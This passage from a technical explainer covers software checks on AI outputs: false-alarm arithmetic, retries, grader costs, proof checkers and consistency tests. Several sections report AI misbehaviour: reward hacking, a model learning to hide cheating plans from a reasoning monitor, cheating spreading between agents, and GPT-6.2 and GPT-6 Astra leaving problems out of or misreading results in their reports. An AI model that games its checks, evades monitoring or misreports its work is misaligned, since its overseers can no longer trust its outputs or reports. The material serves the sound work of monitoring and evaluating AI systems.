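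### False alarms from several checks

Ten independent checks that each flag 1% of correct outputs will together flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of them. The combined rate is lower if the checks tend to flag the same outputs, and it cannot exceed the sum of the separate rates. An engineer who wants ten checks to flag at most 5% of correct outputs can therefore set each check to flag at most 0.5%, whether or not the checks are independent.

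Confirming such low rates takes many correct outputs. If a check's false-alarm rate is f, the chance that it raises no alarm on n correct outputs is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%, so 300 correct invoices without an alarm only limit the rate to about 1%. Showing that a rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 correct outputs without an alarm, and 0.06% takes about 5,000. Running all ten checks on the same outputs is more efficient because the result then applies to all ten checks together.

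Mohammadi's best judge raised no alarms on 100 correct runs, but its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, its precision could therefore be from 55% to 100%.

For checks that give a graded score, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, describe a way to combine several scores while limiting the overall false-alarm rate. For each score, the method finds what share of known correct cases look at least as suspicious as the new one. With four scores and a target of 10%, and leaving out a small safety margin, it raises an alarm in any of these cases:

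- One score is among the most suspicious 1.2%.
- Two scores are among the most suspicious 2.4%.
- Three scores are among the most suspicious 3.6%.
- All four are among the most suspicious 4.8%.

Several moderately suspicious scores can therefore raise an alarm that none would raise alone. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the combination caught 57–71% of the questions that four language models tended to get wrong in one dataset, and 82–91% in another. A single score based on shared wording caught between 30% and 73%. The combination wasn't always the best, but it avoided the worst results. These figures don't test the method's claimed limit on false alarms, because the researchers adjusted the threshold to reach 10%. The scores also need 20 answers per question, so this version takes a lot of computation.

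### Responses to an alarm

| Response | If the output was wrong | If the output was correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log the alarm | The user still receives the error | Nothing changes |
| Block the output | The user receives nothing | The user loses a good output |
| Retry | The new output may be right, or wrong in a way that passes | The user waits, and the new output may be worse |
| Retry with the error message | The model may fix the error or only what the message mentions | The model may change a correct output to satisfy a bad rule |
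| Send to a person or second model | The reviewer may catch the error | The user waits for the reviewer to release it |

Logging is appropriate for alarms from a new soft check, and blocking for those from a hard check. Retrying may remove far fewer errors than the check catches, although the user always gets an answer.

Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are wrong, and the check again has 60% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It catches six of the wrong outputs and misses four. The system retries the six, and three of the new outputs are also wrong but pass the check. Users then receive seven wrong outputs, so the retries removed only 30% of the errors even though the check caught 60%. A log that records only final results would show no problem, because every delivered output passed the check.

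Blocking the flagged outputs would leave four wrong outputs among about 90, but users would also lose four or five correct ones. Sending the flagged outputs to a perfect reviewer would leave the same four errors and keep the correct outputs, but the reviewer would have to check about 11 outputs.

### Passing the check without being right

*DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty et al., 2023) added two commands, "Assert" and "Suggest", to DSPy, a framework for building programs out of language-model calls. Both commands test a condition. If it fails, they show the model its earlier output with an error message and ask it to try again. After a set number of failures, "Assert" stops the program, while "Suggest" logs a warning and continues.

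They tested "Suggest" with GPT-3.5. The table compares results without it and with retries, using the same instructions for each task.

| Task | Rule compliance | Quality of the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions that need several searches | Rules passed: 66.2% to 88.0% | Correct answers: 41.6% to 43.0% |
| Quiz questions | Correct JSON format: 37.6% to 98.8% | Valid quiz questions: 30.5% to 70.5% |
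| Tweets | No hashtags: 19.8% to 67.6% | Overall quality: 30.5% to 30.6% |

Retries helped the quizzes a lot, partly because bad formatting had made so many of them unusable. For the other two tasks, compliance rose much more than quality. The share of tweets faithful to their sources fell from 79.0% to 70.4%. Singhvi and colleagues suggest that fixing one problem can undo the fix for another.

Retrying many times makes this worse, because the inputs that need many attempts tend to be hard. Let c be the chance that a new attempt at a given input is correct. If the system keeps retrying until an output passes, the chance that it delivers a wrong one is:

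(1 − c)(1 − r) / ((1 − c)(1 − r) + c(1 − f))

With the check that has 60% recall and 5% false alarms, the chance of delivering an error is 2% for an easy input with c = 95% and 63% for a hard input with c = 20%. Allowing more attempts can't improve these figures, because the number of attempts allowed doesn't appear in the formula.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming tasks. They accepted a program if it passed a small set of tests, then used a larger set to check whether it was right. The share of accepted programs that were wrong grew with the number of attempts. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in this comparison, even when computing was free. When the harm was large enough relative to the benefit,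 it was best not to try at all. The models are old, but the formula applies to any model with an imperfect check. In an extreme case, Hemmer and colleagues extracted receipts up to 16 times, and far more receipts gained a passing answer than a correct one.

### What to put in the retry message

Recent studies disagree on whether an error message helps a model's retry. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Yuvraj Verma (2026) gave small code-writing models up to eight retries on 378 programming tasks. In one condition, the model received only the original task again, while in another it also saw its failed program and the test results.

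| Model size (parameters) | Solved with a fresh attempt | Solved with the failed program and test results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 73.5% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 81.0% |

Models that saw their failed program wrote nearly the same one again in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% for fresh attempts. Showing them the test results had no measurable benefit over telling them only that the program was wrong. About half of the improvement came in the first two retries. The study used the same tests to accept and score programs, so it doesn't measure how many wrong programs would pass a weaker check.

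In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) found that error messages helped much more when they listed possible commands. Two models played 50 text adventure games, with up to four attempts at each. When a plain error message followed any plan containing an impossible command, one model succeeded in 28% of games and the other in 16%. Adding the location of the error and the command the model had tried raised these rates only to 36% and 18%. Adding a list of up to 12 possible commands to that raised them to 72% and 58%. Whether the information came as ordinary prose or structured data made little difference.

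These results are compatible, because the list of commands gave the model new information about what would work. Ray and Goyal didn't test a fresh attempt, so their study can't show whether it would have done better than the plain message. Few invariant checks can list the right answers. For example, a check that finds an invoice doesn't add up usually can't identify the wrong number. If the message gives only the expected total, the model may change the total and leave the misread price uncorrected. A safer message would list the amounts that appear on the invoice.

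An error message can also leave out some of the errors in an answer. Amit Verma gave nine models up to three retries for each badly formatted answer. With these retries, 948 of 973 runs finished, but Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 9.4 attempts per completed run, compared with three for a run without errors. All of its first answers failed because it had wrapped them in code-block marks. Many were also too long, but the message reported only that the program couldn't read the text. Across all models, 32% of retry messages left out a violation in this way. Whenever Haiku ran out of retries, its last answer was over a length limit that its first answer had also exceeded. Removing the marks before checking would have revealed the length error immediately, though Verma didn't test whether this would reduce retries.

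A reasonable default is to generate a new output from scratch once or twice, adding a message only when that message can include valid alternatives. If the output still fails, the system can block it or send it to a reviewer. The log should keep the first output and its alarm.

### What checks and graders cost

According to *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a coded check runs in microseconds, while a language-model judge takes seconds and uses paid tokens. The trained detectors described in *Grounding Probes* (2026) take between 53 and 198 milliseconds per output on a high-end graphics processor. Mohammadi's judge took 10.4 seconds per run on a workstation, and a majority vote of three judgments took 30.2 seconds with no measurable improvement.

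Methods that compare repeated answers can require more computation than they appear to. *HALT* (2026) points out that one version of SelfCheckGPT needs 20 additional answers before it can give a result. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, therefore separates the time a detector takes to prepare its inputs from the time it takes to calculate a score.

A grader isn't necessarily more reliable than a program, either. *Local-First RSI* (2026) describes a system that tests proposed changes to an agent and keeps those that seem to help. The experiment included useless changes designed to please a judge, for example by adding flattery. A fixed program accepted none of them in 11 trials, while a language-model judge with 32 billion parameters accepted eight. Running the experiment with the program also cost 25–39% less.

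A system can avoid most of a grader's running time by calling the grader only on flagged outputs. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and the cheap check again has 60% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. Suppose the grader rejects 90% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones, takes 10.4 seconds per output, and its errors are independent of the check's results.

| The grader reads | Errors found | False alarms | Grader time |
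| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60 | 495 | None |
| The 555 flagged outputs | 54 | About 50 | 1.6 hours |
| All 10,000 outputs | 90 | 990 | 29 hours |

If the grader reads only the flagged outputs, it removes 90% of the check's false alarms and takes about one-eighteenth of the time it would need to read every output. But it never reads the 40 errors that the check missed, and recall falls from 60% to 54%. In practice, the check and the grader may both wrongly flag an unusual but correct output, so false alarms may fall by less than 90%.

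*MAM-AI* (2026) used this design to audit 2,989 answers from a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. A hallucination detector flagged suspicious answers with a precision of only 36–57%, partly because it also flagged refusals and incomplete answers. GPT-5 then reviewed the flagged answers and identified the real hallucinations. The detector was a 70-billion-parameter model, so it took a lot of compute to run, but a short program could fill the same role.

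Other designs use the lightweight score to decide which outputs need a compute-intensive test. In *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026), sending only 10% of inputs to a compute-intensive detector preserved most of that detector's accuracy. The trade was less favourable in *HalluScan* (2026), whose system sent 40% of questions to a small classifier and the rest to methods that compare several answers. This cut the average cost by a factor of about 1.7, but the AUC fell from 68.8% to 63.4%, losing more than a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

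To catch errors that the check misses, the grader has to check unflagged outputs too. Mohammadi's rules caught 200 of the 300 planted faults, and the judge that checked every step caught 257. Running that judge only on the runs that passed the rules would have caught 259 in total with half as many calls. Most of that reduction comes from the benchmark's unusually high share of faulty runs. If 5% of runs were faulty, the rules would flag only about 3% of all runs, and the judge would still have to check the other 97%.

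Splitting a rule into parts can reduce the grader's work on those outputs. *Not Self-Decidable* gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment. Using a grader for both parts wastes a call on simple arithmetic, while a program alone would approve any on-time disclosure that mentions a conflict.

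## What the checks miss as models become more capable

A check's recall and false-alarm rate depend on the model it monitors. When a team upgrades the model and keeps the check, both can change, and there are five reasons to expect the check to lose value:

1. The remaining errors satisfy the rule.
2. Errors become rarer, so more of the alarms are false.
3. The model runs the same check before it answers.
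4. Training rewards the model for passing the check.
5. People give the model work that has no clear invariant.

### Errors that satisfy the rule

Ginjala and colleagues damaged about 26,500 recordings by silencing 30% of the audio in several places, so speech recognisers had to guess the missing words. They then counted the words each model inserted and how many of those were in repetition loops. A short program can catch loops but not most other inserted words. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

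| Model | Parameters | Inserted words | Share in loops | Inserted words outside loops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper-small | 0.24 billion | 51,797 | 86% | About 7,300 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 1.5 billion | 10,365 | 35% | About 6,700 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 1.7 billion | 1,353 | 3% | About 1,300 |
| Canary-Qwen | 2.5 billion | 4,552 | 30% | About 3,200 |
| Granite-Speech 2B | 2 billion | 7,689 | 49–57% | 3,300–3,900 |
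| Granite-Speech 8B | 8 billion | 10,187 | 49–57% | 4,400–5,200 |

From Whisper-small to large-v3, the number of words in repetition loops fell by 92%, from about 44,500 to 3,600, while other inserted words fell by only about 7%. Nearly all of the improvement was in errors that a repetition check can catch, so the check can catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

The other models fit this pattern less neatly. Granite-Speech 8B is the largest model in the study, yet about half of its inserted words were in loops, and it produced more looped words than Whisper-large-v3. Ginjala and colleagues think the main cause is architectural, namely how strongly a model compresses the audio before its language model reads it. Qwen3 compresses it least and Granite most, and the share of inserted words in loops rises with compression. The models also had different training data, so compression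 may not be the whole explanation.

Loops can return as models get larger. On undamaged recordings of people with Indian accents, loops accounted for 3 of Whisper-small's 166 inserted words, none of the medium version's 79, and 213 of large-v3's 495. Granite-Speech 2B had no looped words on these recordings, while the 8B version had 111. A team that dropped its loop check after testing the medium Whisper would have needed it again after upgrading to large-v3. A few very long loops may explain much of large-v3's count, since the 95% confidence interval for its word error rate on this accent runs from 9% to 44%.

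These figures count words, and one looping clip can contribute hundreds of them, so a loop check wouldn't necessarily catch 86% of Whisper-small's bad transcripts. Whisper could also generate up to 440 tokens per clip in the study, compared with 256 for the newer models, so its loops could run longer.

Drug poses show a similar shift. Most predictions from recent models pass PoseBusters, but many of those are still in the wrong place. Both cases suggest that after a model upgrade, someone should read a sample of unflagged errors and look for new rules that would catch them, though neither case shows that the old checks become useless.

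### Rarer errors and false alarms

A soft check's precision falls as errors become rarer, and it falls further if the remaining errors satisfy the rule more often.

This only happens if errors become rare, and on difficult work they haven't. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare AI agents' work on freelance projects, such as architecture and video editing, with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, a large improvement that still leaves about 84% of projects below the standard.

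*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly. The two leading models met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one in a single try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

As the chart task shows, a monitor's precision is likely to fall when errors become uncommon. That is also when people hand a task over and start reading fewer of the outputs, so the monitor matters more.

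Hard checks avoid this problem, and an engineer can sometimes turn a soft check into a hard one by loosening its limit. The looser check catches fewer errors, but people can still act on its alarms when errors are rare.

### Models that check their own work

A model that can run code can count the rows of a table it has just converted. If it fixes the tables whose row counts are wrong, an outside program that counts rows will find fewer errors.

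Suppose a model produces 100 wrong outputs, 60 of which break a rule. The model then starts testing 90% of its outputs against that rule, finds 54 of the 60 violations and retries those tasks. Half of the retries are right, and the other half are wrong but pass the check. That leaves 73 wrong outputs, only six of which break the rule. The recall of an external monitor that checks the same rule has fallen from 60% to 8%, although users receive 27 fewer errors.

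Low recall in this case is partly a sign of success. It still means that a pass tells the user less than before.

There is little direct evidence on how often models check their own units. In the *AI Buckingham* experiment on engineering data, letting a model revise its answer after a dimensional check helped GPT-4o mini a great deal and GPT-5 mini very little. This may be because newer models already check their own units, but they may also just make fewer such mistakes.

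Capable models can also run a check and misread the result. When Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program that raised an alarm when more than, say, 2% of runs came back empty would have flagged the experiment, even though it couldn't identify the cause. Such an alarm doesn't prove an error, because a very hard task might produce empty answers for good reasons, but it would have prompted a person to investigate.

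An outside check is worth keeping even if the model runs the same one. It covers every output, including those the model didn't test, and it can run on the final file after any later edits. It usually takes very little compute. The engineer should expect few alarms from it and shouldn't treat a lack of alarms as proof that the outputs are right.

### Training against the check

Developers can use a check in training by rewarding the model for each output that passes. The model then gets better at passing the check, but it may not get better at the task.

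Suppose 70% of a model's outputs are correct and pass a check, 10% are wrong but pass, and 20% are wrong and fail. The check's recall, the share of wrong outputs it catches, is 67%. Training then continues until every output passes. If the failing outputs have all become correct, 10% of outputs are still wrong. If they have all become wrong outputs that pass, 30% are wrong. The pass rate is 100% and recall is zero in both cases, so telling them apart requires grading the outputs in another way.

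Researchers have found models in several settings that learned to satisfy a grader without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes a model that learned to make programming tests report success without writing a working program. The researchers could often detect this by monitoring the model's written reasoning. When they used the monitor in training to penalise reasoning that revealed such plans, the model learned to hide the plans and often continued to cheat.

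Reward hacking can also spread between models that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) found that most agents that rarely cheated alone cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

Training a model on a check does more harm when the check is easy to pass without doing the task. An empty transcript passes checks for loops and excessive speech rate. A summary without any numbers passes a check that traces numbers to the source, and an unedited document passes a round-trip check. A model trained on one of these checks alone could learn to leave out content or make no edits. A row-by-row comparison would be much harder to pass without converting the table correctly, so it is safer to train on.

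Adding an opposite requirement can help as well, as Zolkepli did by training speech recognisers on spoken stock phrases as well as on noise.

Another precaution is to use some checks only for monitoring, not for training. If the model passes the training checks more often but fails the others as often as before, it may be learning to pass those checks instead of learning the task. This works best when the two groups test different properties. Limits on text length and word count, for example, are too similar to provide much independent evidence.

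A company that uses somebody else's model often can't find out which checks its developer trained on. Even without training a model, the company can create the same pressure towards wrong outputs that pass its checks, either by choosing the prompt with the highest pass rate or by retrying until an output passes.

### Work with no clear rule

A program can easily test whether a chart has labels on both axes, but testing whether the chart's point is clear is much harder. In one of Epoch's tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 was given many examples of the group's style and still produced a graph cluttered with information. A limit on the number of labels might have caught this, but it would also flag some good charts.

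*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round of these tests with six models. None met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task. People graded the work by hand, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. None of these failures has an obvious invariant to check. Asking the same model to judge the work isn't a reliable substitute, because the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

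Some open-ended tasks do have a clear test, but running it is expensive. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a technique for training AI models that matched a recent one by human researchers. The agents' best results reached only 15% of the human technique's gains. These gains can be measured objectively, but only by training a model, and the agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

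Office work provides contrary evidence. Zapier, which sells automation software, has published a benchmark with more than 600 tasks in six areas of business. Each task gives the agent a request to carry out in its own small simulated company. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* explains that scoring is based only on the data the agent leaves behind, not its reply, so an agent cannot raise its score by claiming to have finished. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score on the human-resources tasks, at 43%.

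Zapier's designers know what the data should look like at the end of each task. A runtime monitor has to work without that information, but it can apply weaker rules. If an agent has to refund three customers, the monitor can check that it issued three refunds, that each one matches an order, and that no other customer's record changed. These are the same kinds of conservation rule that apply to a table or an invoice, and they don't cover whether the agent wrote the customers a good apology.

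#### Problems that the model doesn't report

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models have a different problem. In the company's safety tests, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra overall but more often left known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

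A reader may have no way to notice this from a well-written report. A program with access to the agent's log can look for it, even when the work itself is open-ended:

1. List every file named in the task that the agent tried and failed to open.
2. Remove any that it opened successfully later.
3. Search the report for the names of the remaining files.
4. Raise an alarm if a name is missing.

This check can raise false alarms, because the agent may have found the same data elsewhere, or the report may mention "last year's sales figures" without giving the file name. It also misses a report that names the file but omits that the agent never read it. Even so, it tests something that matters to the user without requiring a definition of a good report.

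### Proof checkers

Proof checkers are the strongest counterexample to the idea that simple programs can't judge very capable models. They work like this:

1. A person or a model writes a claim in a formal language, such as Lean.
2. The model writes a proof in which every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic.
3. A small program called the kernel checks each step against those rules.
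4. If any step breaks a rule, the kernel rejects the proof.

Most invariants are necessary but not sufficient for a correct output. For a formal proof, following the rules at every step is both necessary and sufficient. In the notation used earlier, with x as the claim, I(x) and C(x) are the same set. A more capable model may find proofs no person would have thought of, but it can't make the checker accept an invalid one. The exceptions are bugs in the kernel and proofs that rely on extra assumptions, which the checker can list.

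Training on this check is also less risky, because a model can pass only by proving the claim. The check works even in areas where few people could judge the proof by reading it.

Proof checking is becoming practical for ordinary software too. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Work like this used to take years; verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

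A proof covers only the statement it proves. For example, one proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is much stronger than testing a few thousand inputs, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs. It also doesn't rule out wrong results, which can occur without a memory error.

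Writing the right statement to prove can be hard. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts a list and prove that it works. The statement must require that the output is in ascending order and that it contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. If the statement requires only ascending order, a useless program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and even a perfect kernel will accept the proof.

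The risk is smaller for a famous mathematical problem, because the statement is short and many people can examine it. A company's payroll system has no agreed specification of what "correct" means, so somebody has to write one. If the model writes it, a person has to read it carefully. With a proof checker, people then have to review only the specification instead of the whole program.

### Consistency tests where nobody knows the answer

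Many claims have no formal proof. A chess engine's judgement of a complicated position may be better than any grandmaster's, and nobody can yet know whether a forecast about next year is right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests such systems with metamorphic relations that people can verify.

#### Chess

They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. It scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Some changes to a position shouldn't affect this score. For example, if a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who should win. The table shows how often two scores that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

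| Change to the position | Positions tested | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

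Large differences occurred in only 0.09% of the 200,000 positions, or about 180. The rotation test had more chances to find a failure than the other tests because it tried seven versions of each position and kept the largest difference. It also used randomly generated positions, while the others used positions from a database of games.

In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. The move was a blunder that gave White an opportunity for checkmate. A beginner could see that the two estimates can't both be right, even without knowing which was wrong.

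Leela gets stronger when it examines more possible continuations, and this reduced its failures, though slowly. Eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. Each doubling of search removed roughly the same share of the remaining failures. If that continued, a hundredfold reduction would take about 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

Testing random positions also underestimates how many failures exist. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures when they used a search method that gradually changed positions to make Leela less consistent. A monitor running on ordinary games would rarely encounter these positions, but an opponent who wanted to exploit the engine might look for them.

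#### Forecasts

The same approach works for forecasts. A team can't win a tournament without surviving the group stage, so a model that gives it a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 violated such rules many times. The models sometimes predicted that a sporting record would get worse from one year to the next, which is impossible. Both models are long out of date, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

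*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) examines whether consistency is related to accuracy. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09.

One of its measures of inconsistency treats the forecasts as betting prices and calculates the profit a trader could guarantee by trading against them. Suppose a model gives a law a 60% chance of passing by June and a 50% chance of passing by December. A trader could sell a €1 bet on June for 60 cents and buy one on December for 50. If the law passes by June, the two payouts cancel out. If it passes between June and December, the trader gains another euro. The trader makes at least 10 cents whatever happens, so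 the two forecasts can't both be right.

For some rules, forecasters with fewer violations also had clearly better Brier scores, but for others there was little connection. The choice of rule can matter a lot. For example, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. But it fails the rule that the chance of A and B both happening equals the chance of A times the chance of B given A, because it answers 50% where the rule requires 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

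A strong correlation could help someone choose between forecasters before any outcomes are known. It doesn't show that an alarm identifies a bad forecast, because it is measured across forecasters rather than individual forecasts. In Cho and colleagues' tests on language tasks, an individual violation was almost no help in predicting whether the original answer was wrong.

Consistency tests also can't catch a falsehood that the model applies consistently, just as a metamorphic test can't catch an error that appears under every paraphrase. A model that wrongly predicts a bank is about to fail can give high odds to a fall in the bank's share price and low odds to its next dividend, and the forecasts will all agree. Removing an inconsistency doesn't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate. If the model changes both forecasts about the law to 55%, the trader can no longer make a guaranteed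 profit, but the true probability may be 5%.
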